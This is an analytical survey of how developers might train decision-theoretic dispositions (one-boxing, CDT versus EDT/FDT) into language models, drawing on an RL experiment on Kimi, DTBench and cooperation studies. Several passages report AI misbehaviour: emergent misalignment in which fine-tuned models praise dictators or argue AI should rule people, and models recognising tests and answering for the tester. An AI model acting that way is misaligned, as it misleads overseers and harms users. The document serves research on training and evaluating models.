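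A developer's biggest advantage over natural selection is probably that she can choose the training environment. Natural selection couldn't shape how people treat exact copies or nearly perfect predictors, because human ancestors seldom if ever met any. A developer can have a system play a million games against a copy of itself and decide whether the two share a random seed. She has less control over a language model's training text, because she selects it in bulk and reads almost none of it. She also can't choose everyone the finished system will interact with.

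A developer can also inspect the results of training and discard them. She can give the same system Newcomb's problem a hundred times in different words, then go back to last week's version if she dislikes the answers. Natural selection eliminates failures only after they have failed in real life, and it can't rerun a life with one detail changed. But an AI system may act differently in tests than in use. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how many descendants an animal actually leaves, which the animal can't fake even if it fools rivals and mates.

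Developers and natural selection also differ in how much they specify directly. The human genome holds roughly 750 megabytes (about 3 billion letters at two bits each), while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't set them one by one. It can influence how the brain learns and what feels good or bad, and experience shapes much of the rest. Selection could have made one-boxing more common only through genes that still made it more likely after twenty years of upbringing.

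A training process changes the weights themselves in response to what the system does, so a developer can reward one-boxing and shape behaviour more directly than selection could. She still can't write a decision theory into the system, so she has to choose examples and hope that it generalises from them as she intended.

### The dispute over the evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison with evolution holds in the most important respect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that optimizing a system for a target does not give the system that target as its own goal. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and sweeten their food with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. When sweet things were usually nourishing, a taste for sweetness worked about as well as a desire for calories. That stopped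 being true once people invented artificial sweeteners. Similarly, AI systems with many different motives could get the same score in training but behave very differently once they have new options.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks this compares the wrong things. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that selection shaped the genome rather than training anyone's brain directly. The genome set up a reward system and a way of learning, and people then learned what to want during their own lives. Modern people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it. Pope concludes that a developer shouldn't reward behaviour she doesn't want. He also argues that modern humans, who grew up with different experiences from their ancestors, are more like the result of a new training run on different data than like a trained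 system that went wrong after release.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, reaches a similar view by a different argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about as wide a range of things as people can.) Evolution had to search blindly for the brain's learning algorithm, but Byrnes expects human engineers to do most of the work of designing AGI's. He therefore compares a training run to one lifetime of learning rather than to the evolution of a species. He finds this less reassuring than Pope does. People don't simply come to want what their reward system evolved to promote, and Byrnes thinks AI that learns as brains do could still develop dangerous motives.

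A defender of the analogy can accept the point about lifetimes and still argue that the result of training can differ from its target. Parents who reward honesty raise some honest children and some who have learned not to get caught. An optimizer likewise responds only to a system's outputs, so it can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour throughout training. Pope's side can answer that training doesn't select among those motives at random. Some ways of generalizing from the examples are much easier to learn than others, and developers can test which ones a system has learned and then add more examples.

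Evolution adds little to the argument at this point. Human history shows that a powerful optimizer can produce something that doesn't share its target, but it is a single case with a very indirect mechanism, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often the same thing will happen to her. The disagreement is ultimately about how trained systems generalize to new situations, and experiments on trained systems provide far more direct evidence about that.

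### How dispositions differ from goals

Both sides are mainly arguing about goals, and their arguments apply somewhat differently to decision dispositions. A developer usually has some goal in mind for her system, and many of her training examples bear on it, but few of them distinguish between rival decision theories. The worry about goals is that the system won't end up with the one she intended, whereas she often hasn't intended any particular decision disposition.

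If she does aim for a particular disposition, her task is in one way easier, because a disposition, unlike a goal, is itself behaviour. She can reward it directly by including Newcomb-like problems in training. Pope's argument is most convincing for problems much like those she scored, where she can reasonably expect to get what she rewarded.

Yudkowsky and Soares's worry also applies when a trained system faces unfamiliar problems. A system that learned to one-box might have learned to act on correlations, to trust predictors, or just to refuse the smaller prize. These habits lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but they can lead to different choices against a copy or a blackmailer. Even among people, small differences can change the answer. The online workers chose differently in the two experiments, although the payoffs and the machine's record were the same.

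A disposition may also be less durable than a goal. An agent normally has a reason to keep its goals, because a later self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. But a follower of CDT can have a reason to become a one-boxer before a predictor examines it. A commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* says that Joyce and many two-boxers accept this. So even a system successfully trained to follow CDT might stop following it when it expected someone to predict its choices, much as people sign contracts to bind themselves in advance.

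## Language models: how precisely and predictably training sets decision behaviour

The most direct way for a developer to find out how much control training gives her would be to train one language model with two recipes that differ in a single setting. She would run each recipe with several random seeds and give every finished model Newcomb-like problems unlike any used in its training. If the models from one recipe kept one-boxing and the models from the other kept two-boxing, under every wording she tried, she would have shown control. She would also have shown that she could predict the result if she had written down beforehand which recipe would lead to which choice.

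Nobody appears to have published that experiment in full, although a company could have run it privately. In the closest published experiment, researchers trained one model against copies of itself and then asked for its views on decision theory. The rest of the evidence comes from questioning already-trained models and from research on how the effects of narrow training spread to other behaviour.

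### What the full test would need

A simple game would be enough for the training, such as a prisoner's dilemma between the model and a copy of itself, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. The two recipes would differ only in the reward. One would reward each answer with the model's own points, which should train defection, and the other with both players' points, which should train cooperation.

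The developer wouldn't need many seeds. If she ran each recipe three times and the recipes made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the three models she expected to cooperate more would all cooperate more than any of the other three.

The final problems should include one with a partner who is certain to defect, to detect a model that simply seeks high payoffs for both players. The developer should also check what each model believes about the predictor.

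### Training Kimi against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a LessWrong post, ran roughly half of this test on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each posing a one-round prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. In one, two stallholders at a one-day fair each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. Others hide the dilemma in a trivial task, such as naming a colour, where a warm colour counts as cooperating and a cool one as defecting.

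For each prompt, Kimi wrote 16 answers at a time. The researchers scored each answer by the points it would earn on average against the other 15, and the optimizer made answers that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose *k* of the 16 answers cooperate, and the payoffs are as above. Their scores are

cooperating: [(k − 1) − (16 − k)] / 15
defecting: 2k / 15

Defecting scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than cooperating, whatever *k* is. Everybody earns more in a cooperative group, but the optimizer only compares answers within a group, so that benefit doesn't affect the update. Like the usual self-play update, this one should train defection.

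The run converged after 70 steps. In an answer from the first step, Kimi reasoned that an identical copy would reach the same conclusion, and held its price. By step 70, it still mentioned that the other stallholder was a copy, but it reasoned that its choice couldn't influence a move made at the same time, and slashed its price.

The change also spread to abstract questions. Over 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT as the correct decision theory. The researchers also used 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, none of which had been used in training. On 24 of them, the model's answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32 percent of the questions on which the original model had given an answer that only EDT supports.

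This is good evidence that a training setting can influence a language model's decision disposition, and the researchers expected the direction of the change. It is much weaker evidence of control, because they report results from only one final run, without a second recipe that rewards cooperation or a control run on unrelated tasks. They give a probability of about 2 in 10³⁸ that the 3.4-fold change arose by chance, but that figure covers only answers sampled from this one trained model. It doesn't measure how often another run with a different seed would produce the same result.

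The prompts also complicate the interpretation. In half of them, a lone defector earned 10 points instead of 2. If two copies each cooperate independently with probability *p*, each then averages

9p − 8p²

This is highest when *p* is 9/16, which earns each copy about 2.5 points, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. A policy-level reasoner would therefore defect fairly often in those prompts, but not always, because constant defection earns nothing. Four prompts also stated that the model's choice had no causal or direct effect on the other player's. This may have taught the model to reason in causal terms.

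A commenter on the post suggests another explanation. A model that learns to defect may start endorsing CDT because its training text about the prisoner's dilemma usually associates the two. If so, the training changed the model's opinions but not necessarily how it would act in, for example, a blackmail case. Testing the model on unfamiliar decisions as well as on opinions would help to settle this.

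### The same shift under different wordings

How large the change looks depends heavily on the question. The post gives these results for four questions.

| Question and answer counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? (Yes) | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma? (Yes) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
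| Given that LessWrong users favour one-boxing, EDT or CDT? (CDT) | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? (Yes) | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The first two questions are nearly equivalent, because most LessWrong users think cooperation is rational there, yet the change shows only in answers to the first. When the forum's name was in the question, the model tended to reason its way back to agreeing with the forum. Measured as causal specificity, knowing whether a model has had this training gives about 0.76 bits of information about its answer to the first question, none about the second and 0.02 bits about the third.

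Even before training, Kimi sometimes made hostile remarks about LessWrong when it favoured CDT. In 1,000 samples from the untrained model, just over half of the answers in favour of CDT contained such a remark. The researchers had at first taken this hostility for a side effect of training, because after an earlier experimental run Kimi chose CDT and described LessWrong as a community of "wannabe rationalists". Training had made answers in favour of CDT more common, and the remarks became more common as a result. The last row of the table even suggests the opposite effect. A developer who compared one transcript from before training with one from after it would have reported a side effect, although the behaviour was mostly there already.

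### A set of Newcomb-like questions

The 130 attitude questions belong to DTBench, a dataset that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by Oesterheld. The 407 capability questions have correct answers, for example about what a given theory recommends in some situation, and random guessing would get 40 percent of them right. The attitude questions have no correct answers and measure what the model favours, such as whether it would recommend one-boxing.

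This separation matters because a model can apply a theory reliably only if it can work out what the theory recommends. If a model two-boxes because it has misread the problem, its choice isn't evidence that it favours CDT.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the 2024 paper found that models with better decision-theoretic capabilities were more likely to one-box, as were models with higher scores on general tests. In June 2025, another writer tried Newcomb's problem on the models then available, and all of them one-boxed. The post repeated the exercise with models current in early 2026, and its title states the findings. "Smoking" refers to a problem similar to the kitten case, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. A "thirder" answers "a third" in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the philosophical problem on which Conitzer's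 puzzle about the forgetful car is based.

The capability questions are now nearly too easy to be a useful test. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, answers 98 percent of them correctly. The link between capability and attitudes has persisted. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* notes that Anthropic, in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, found that more capable models gave answers more favourable to EDT.

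The trend towards answers favourable to EDT is equally compatible with a growing preference for FDT. Contributors to the dataset explain, in the discussion below a commentary on Anthropic's evaluation called *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that the two theories agree on nearly all the questions. The dataset can therefore show that a model has moved away from CDT, but it is poor at showing which theory the model now favours. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* remarks that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked outright. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, both named FDT in 100 out of 100 samples.

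Some questions also measure things other than decision theory. Cooper went through the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. On 13 of them EDT and FDT agree, so the model was departing from both. Another 4 were unclear or involved some difference between the theories, and she calls the other 16 confounded. In one of these, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT prescribes, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The scoring counts that as the CDT answer, but someone could also answer "no" because they think assistants have no such duty.

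None of this shows which part of training produces the preference for one-boxing. More capable models differ from weaker ones in size, training text, rewards and how long they reason before answering. Perhaps better reasoning leads to one-boxing, or perhaps newer models were trained on more arguments for it. Developers could produce one-boxing models for years without having chosen any setting for that purpose. If they wanted two-boxing models instead, they couldn't work out which setting to change from a correlation between finished models.

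### Cooperation with similar models

Answering questions about decision theories is different from playing a game. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

With a score, six of the nine behaved much alike. They always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, and they reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. Kimi K2.6 was one of these, so the training against copies removed a tendency that the released model showed quite clearly. The other three went their own ways. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70 percent cooperation at a score of 80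 percent and then fell to zero above it. (Each figure comes from only ten samples. A model that really cooperates half the time would produce seven or more cooperative answers in about 17 percent of such batches.)

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation isn't altruistic. A second language model labelled the justifications in it. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification everywhere, while maximising the total for both players was mostly absent. Arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same choice became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96 percent of cases. This reasoning fits a selfish follower of EDT better than a follower of CDT who values her partner's payoff, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer.

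The dispositions were less stable than the smooth rise in cooperation suggests. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt gave the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three models cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 which test the score supposedly came from, its odd drop disappeared and it cooperated at high rates from about 60 percent upward.

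The researchers then told five of the models that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which is no evidence of how anyone will play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. A follower of EDT should cooperate only if her choice is evidence about her partner's. These models had learned a cruder rule, perhaps to cooperate when a high number appears next to the word "similarity".

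Someone other than the trainer can therefore strongly influence what such a model does. When the researchers calculated scores from the models' actual answers to a very hard exam, on which the models often disagreed, the models defected almost every time. The same models, without any retraining, mostly cooperated when the scores came from answers to questions about moral reasoning or personality.

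### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer also needs to know what side effects a change in training will have. The best-known unexpected one is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and first reported it in 2025. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes praised dictators or argued that AI should rule over people. The effect largely disappeared when the examples contained the same sort of code but the user had asked for insecure code for a class.

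*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the older finding that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. It also reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, and even when the training adjusts only a rank-1 adapter, a tiny set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three explanations. One is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from its training text, which fine-tuning strengthens. Another is that the model learns the intention implied by the examples, which would explain the harmless classroom version. The third is based on properties of the training process. The paper argues that nobody can test these explanations against each other while every group uses different training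 set-ups. It therefore proposes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

The Kimi experiment could have included such a pairing. If the same number of training steps on a harmless game had also moved the model towards CDT, the defection wouldn't have caused the shift.

These experiments studied harmful conduct rather than Newcomb's problem, but they bear on decision dispositions in two ways. First, a developer could change how her model treats predictors and copies while training it for something else, just as Betley's group changed their model's politics by teaching it to write bad code. Second, if the explanation in terms of intention is right, she can't foresee the effect by looking only at which acts she rewards. Rewarding defection in a game described as a battle between ruthless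 traders might generalise differently from rewarding it in a game about naming colours.

### Forecasting the effects before training

Such effects would be much less of a problem for the developer's control if researchers could predict them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the search should start from the training data. It criticises researchers for collecting new odd behaviours and for explaining them by treating models like people. The paper instead examines how similar the training examples and the later test questions are in the model's internal representations before any fine-tuning. Behaviours that people see as unrelated may be closely related in the original model's representations.

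Emergent misalignment is uneven, so a fine-tuned model may answer one question badly and the next one well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the original model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a question, could predict the alignment scores of answers after fine-tuning. It also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions, and that the shifts were more similar where the two sets of activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning.

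A developer could try the same with decision problems. Before training a model on price wars, she could check how close its internal representations of the price-war prompts are to that of Newcomb's problem, and expect the training to carry over more if they are close. Nobody seems to have tested this. Such a predictor also has to learn from the scores of already fine-tuned models, so it may do poorly on a new kind of training.

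*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also tried to avoid the broad effect by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. None of the strong runs achieved better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss, which measures how badly a model fits its examples. This persistence is encouraging for predicting the effect but discouraging for controlling it, since a developer would probably have to change the examples rather than the schedule.

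The most successful forecast of decision dispositions so far comes from the Kimi experiment, where a few lines of algebra about which answers the update would reinforce predicted defection in the training games. The same algebra couldn't have predicted that support for CDT would rise 3.4-fold, or that mentioning LessWrong would hide part of the change.

### What later testing can correct

A developer who can't predict a model's dispositions can still train it, test it and fix any problems she finds. This works best for behaviour that is common and easy to provoke. For example, a developer testing Kimi would have noticed at once that it had started defecting against its copies, and she could have gone back to an earlier version.

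Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model gives a certain answer 10 percent of the time, a sample of 20 answers has about a 12 percent chance of missing it. More samples solve that problem but don't remove the effect of a question's wording. Twenty thousand answers to the question about LessWrong might have suggested that Kimi still thought cooperation rational, though 20 answers to the plainer question showed the opposite.

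Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The untrained Kimi wrote that a question from the dataset might come from a benchmark on whether models follow majority opinion. Halfway through the training against copies, Kimi wrote that the prompt for the price-card game might be testing which style of reasoning it would use. A model that gets 98 percent of the capability questions right can usually tell which answer belongs to which theory. Its answers then partly reflect its guess about what the tester wants, and it may choose differently in a negotiation over real money.

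Once a test has found an unwanted disposition, the developer can train against it. The Kimi researchers think ordinary training towards the desired disposition might easily override what the model learned from the games, though they haven't tried it. The developer has to keep some test problems out of training, because good results on problems the model was trained on may only mean that it has learned those problems.

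The researchers also sketch a contest between a team that tries to train sympathy for CDT into a model and a team that tries to prevent this. The defenders might teach the model to pick whichever policy it would selfishly want all its instances to follow. In the original game such a model always cooperates, so the optimizer never has a defection to reinforce. The attackers can respond by giving a lone defector 4 points. The best shared policy is then to cooperate only three quarters of the time, so the model defects often enough for training to reinforce defection until the model always defects. The defenders could then give the model an outside source of random numbers, so that it can keep cooperating three quarters of the time.

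Another defence is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training to reason by CDT. The developer hopes the model will associate this reasoning with the instruction and stop using it without the instruction. But the instruction could instead make the model defect often enough for training to reinforce defection, and some of the habit might remain after the instruction is removed.

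Developers can also try to adjust a finished model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed pattern called a steering vector to its activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies one-boxing among other behaviours, and its materials show how hard it is to isolate a decision disposition. The instruction for one-boxing is to answer as somebody who trusts predictive systems and thinks of the long term. The instruction for two-boxing is to answer as somebody who is sceptical of such systems and wants immediate, guaranteed rewards. A vector built from that contrast may change what the model believes about the predictor, or how patient it is, without changing its decision theory, since a follower of CDT takes both boxes even when trusting and patient.

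### What published principles ask for

Some developers also write down how they want their models to behave and use the document in training. Some passages in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) resemble policy-level reasoning, though none of the relevant passages tells the company's models to follow EDT or CDT. The document asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to choose a response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and it notes that copies of a model make correlated choices.

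The request to think in policies is less of a commitment than it may seem. The document discusses a user who says she is a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. Suppose helping a real nurse is worth 1, helping a pretender is worth −10, and 95 percent of the people who send this message are nurses. Helping one unknown sender then has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and helping all of 1,000 senders has an expected value of 450. Any decision theory would accept the second calculation, because it is the first one repeated 1,000 times.

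The theories can recommend different actions once people learn the policy and respond to it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* objects that users will find out which claims get them the answer they want and will tell others. It concludes that the model needs a way of deciding that still works when users largely know it. If the share of real nurses falls to 80 percent, helping has an expected value of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. A model that takes today's senders as given will help, while one that considers how its policy affects who writes tomorrow will ask for better evidence. This is the difference between action-level learning and policy-level selection in Bell's version of Newcomb's problem, with the users in the predictor's place.

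Anthropic's remarks on honesty need no unusual decision theory. Anthropic writes that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", because it talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in Claude afterwards. The lie would cause that damage, so a follower of CDT who values trust would be honest for the same reason. The point about correlated copies can also be read causally. If all copies share a flaw, they make the same mistake thousands of times, and a developer has reason to worry about that whichever decision theory she holds.

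These passages state what Anthropic wants, and the available tests don't show whether the document achieves it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which defected against a partner described as 100 percent similar, came out in 2025, before Anthropic published this version. Opus 4.7 came later, and its answers lean away from CDT, as the passage on policies might suggest. But more capable models already leaned that way in the 2024 results, so the document can't be the whole explanation. To measure the effect of these passages, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without them, several times each, and compare how the resulting models act when they face a predictor or a copy.

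## Which decision disposition a developer would have reason to instil

Even if a developer could reliably train whichever disposition she wanted, which the evidence on language models doesn't yet establish, she would need a decision theory to choose which one to train. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) recounts Skyrms's 1982 observation that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision problem, and that a theory applied to this problem may recommend one of its rivals. Oesterheld similarly notes that people who had found the right theory for themselves might still want to put a different one in an AI.

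### When the predictor gets her information

Suppose a system will face Newcomb's problem once, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. The developer cares only about how much money the system wins.

If the predictor examines the finished system before filling the box, training affects the prediction. One-boxers then average 900,000 and two-boxers 101,000, so a developer who follows CDT trains a one-boxer. She does this even though she would take both boxes if she faced the choice herself. A developer who follows EDT gets the same figures and also trains a one-boxer.

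Now suppose the predictor never sees the system. She studied the developer's record, forecast what kind of system the developer would train, and filled the box or left it empty before training began. Training can no longer affect what is in the box, so the CDT developer trains a two-boxer for the extra 1,000. The EDT developer treats training a one-boxer as evidence that the predictor expected one, and so still expects 900,000 from training a one-boxer and 101,000 from training a two-boxer.

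| Developer follows | Predictor examines the finished system | Predictor relied on the developer's record |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | trains a one-boxer | trains a two-boxer |
| EDT | trains a one-boxer | trains a one-boxer |

(The bottom right entry assumes that the developer's choice still gives her new evidence about the prediction. If she already knows herself well enough, Eells's argument for two-boxing applies to her too.)

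A CDT developer may not know which of these situations she is in. Let *z* be the probability that the predictor will examine the finished system. Training a one-boxer gains 799,000 if the predictor does so and loses 1,000 if she doesn't, so it is the better choice if

799,000 · z > 1,000 · (1 − z)

which means that *z* is above 0.125 percent. With these prizes, she will train a two-boxer only if she is almost certain that the prediction came first.

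Timing matters in the same way for copies. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Like Conitzer's car company, someone who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, even if she reasons causally. If she can reprogram only one copy afterwards, under CDT she should make it defect, since that copy then gets 1 more whatever the other does.

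A CDT developer who expects her system to meet many predictors therefore has reason to train it to one-box when the predictor's information comes from after training and to two-box when it comes from before. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT at any time *t* recommends adopting a rule that will always do whatever causal reasoning at time *t* would have picked. A system that left training in March would then one-box for a predictor who scanned it in April and two-box for one who had only read the developer's file in February, even if both were equally accurate.

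### Theories that recommend a rival

Meacham calls a decision theory self-recommending if its followers behave in a way that is best by the theory's own standard. CDT isn't self-recommending when the predictor examines the finished system, because under CDT the developer should train a system that doesn't follow CDT.

EDT can fail too. Meacham discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win the bet. An EDT bettor backs the Red Sox whatever she announces, because he would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2. Over the ten games he can expect to lose $7, while a CDT bettor, who ignores the announcements and always backs the Yankees,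 can expect to win $7. An EDT developer who calculated this before the series would train a system that backs the Yankees.

Soares and Fallenstein give a costlier example. A trading system thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and who can predict the system perfectly, sends it a demand for $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. When an EDT system receives the demand, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays. In millions of dollars, the expected losses of the two dispositions are

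paying: 0.996 · 100 + 0.004 · 150 = 100.2
refusing: 0.004 · 150 = 0.6

Before any demand arrives, an EDT developer can make this comparison and train a system that refuses.

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that such cases needn't count against a theory if its followers would do well when able to bind themselves in advance. Meacham rejects this defence because an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. A developer does have such an option, since training can bind the system before the problem arises. But even a CDT agent who can bind herself will take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. Similarly, the CDT developer trains a two-boxer when the predictor relied on the developer's record.

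Meacham also describes his own policy-level theory, "cohesive" decision theory, which has an evidential and a causal version. It scores complete strategies by the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the agent's first beliefs as the initial probabilities, and prefers the beliefs she ought to have without any evidence. A developer who built a system that follows this theory would have to decide what counts as its initial probabilities and whether it uses the evidential or the causal version.

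### Rational irrationality

Philosophers had already asked whether it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man hands over the gold in his safe. The robber may kill the whole family even if he gets the gold, because they could identify his car. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats and torture no longer influence him and the robber has no reason to stay. Parfit thinks it is rational to take the drug, but he doesn't think this makes the man's crazy behaviour afterwards rational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

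David Gauthier disagreed, and *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) reconstructs his argument. If people are disposed to break promises whenever doing so benefits them, others can partly detect this disposition and will leave them out of beneficial agreements. They would therefore do better to be trustworthy. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests, so it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for the agent.

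Parfit's counterexample involves two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb and enslaves the other with threats, which he always carries out. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave knows that refusing will kill them both, but his disposition makes him refuse. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but not to withhold the coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational, but later held that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives worse.

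A developer can face the same risk with money at stake. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer can release a virus that will cost him and the trading system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying. But suppose he always attacks a system that would pay, and attacks one that would refuse only when he misjudges it, which happens with probability *e*. A payer then loses $100 million and a refuser loses $150 million times *e* on average, so refusing is the better disposition if *e* is below two thirds. If *e* is 10 percent, the refuser loses $15 million on average, but whenever he does attack, it loses $50 million more than it would have by paying.

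The dispute about whether that refusal is rational makes little difference to what the developer should train. Parfit says that he and Gauthier agree that people should acquire such dispositions if they can, and disagree only about whether the resulting acts are rational. Gauthier thought that people might be unable to form an intention to retaliate if they considered retaliation irrational, but a developer can train a system to refuse to pay by rewarding refusal, whether or not the system believes that refusing is rational.

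The dispute matters in practice if the developer can still change the system after the prediction. Suppose the predictor has examined a one-boxer and filled the opaque box. A CDT developer could then gain another 1,000 by retraining the system to take both boxes. If the predictor foresees this, it will leave the box empty from the start. The developer therefore benefits from training a one-boxer only if she can convince the predictor that she won't retrain it. By her own causal reasoning, it would be worth paying up to 799,000 beforehand to give up the ability to retrain it.

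### Judging a theory by its results

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants a closer connection between rationality and doing well. He proposes using thought experiments to test decision theories, roughly as pharmacologists use trials to test medicines. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing earns 1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory that people follow and lets the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one-boxing end up far richer. Greene thinks theories are the right thing to vary, and that one-boxing can then be defended in purely causal terms.

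His approach doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. In the smoking problem, neither a person's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition that causes both smoking and cancer, so following a theory that rules out smoking would deprive her of the pleasure without preventing cancer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the volume containing Greene's chapter, says that most of the contributors instead assess the rationality of choices first.

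Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of CDT, EDT and FDT could all agree that it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. They argue that it would then be strange if a different theory were correct and parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children. Parfit's reply to Gauthier applies here too. A father can be glad that his daughter has a profitable disposition and still think that some of her choices are mistakes, just as he could be glad that she took the drug during a robbery.

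Greene's test resembles the developer's position when the predictor examines the finished system, because the developer can vary the system's disposition and the predictor will respond to the change. When the predictor relied on the developer's record, the test's result depends on what the experimenter varies. If the experimenter varies only the system's disposition, two-boxers earn 1,000 more, because the prediction came before training. If the experimenter varies the developer's own decision theory, developers who train one-boxers do better, because the predictor was forecasting what kind of developer each would be. A developer told to judge by results therefore still has to decide which results count before she can settle whether to train a one-boxer.

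### Leaving the decision to the system

A developer who can't settle these questions might leave them to the system. Bostrom, for example, proposes specifying the theory indirectly, as the one people would want the AI to use after long reflection. The wording matters because a committed two-boxer could reflect for years, conclude that CDT is correct, and still want the AI to one-box for predictors who will examine it. Asking her which theory is correct would therefore get a different answer from asking which theory she wants the AI to use. The AI also needs an interim theory to use until it has an answer, and a disposition to adopt that answer once it has one.

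Another option is to let the system improve its own way of deciding. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) discusses reflective consistency, which a theory has if its followers wouldn't want to rewrite themselves to follow a different one. Soares and Fallenstein consider whether programmers could leave the whole problem to a system that rewrites itself, since it would have an incentive to correct its mistakes. They object that it would judge each possible change by the theory it already had.

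In their example, a CDT agent will play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and it can rewrite itself either before or after it is copied. Before the copying, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because both players will inherit the change. If the agent misses that opportunity, CDT recommends that it stay as it is, because CDT treats the copy's decision as independent of the agent's own. The agent's goals are the same at both times, so the recommendations differ only because of the timing.

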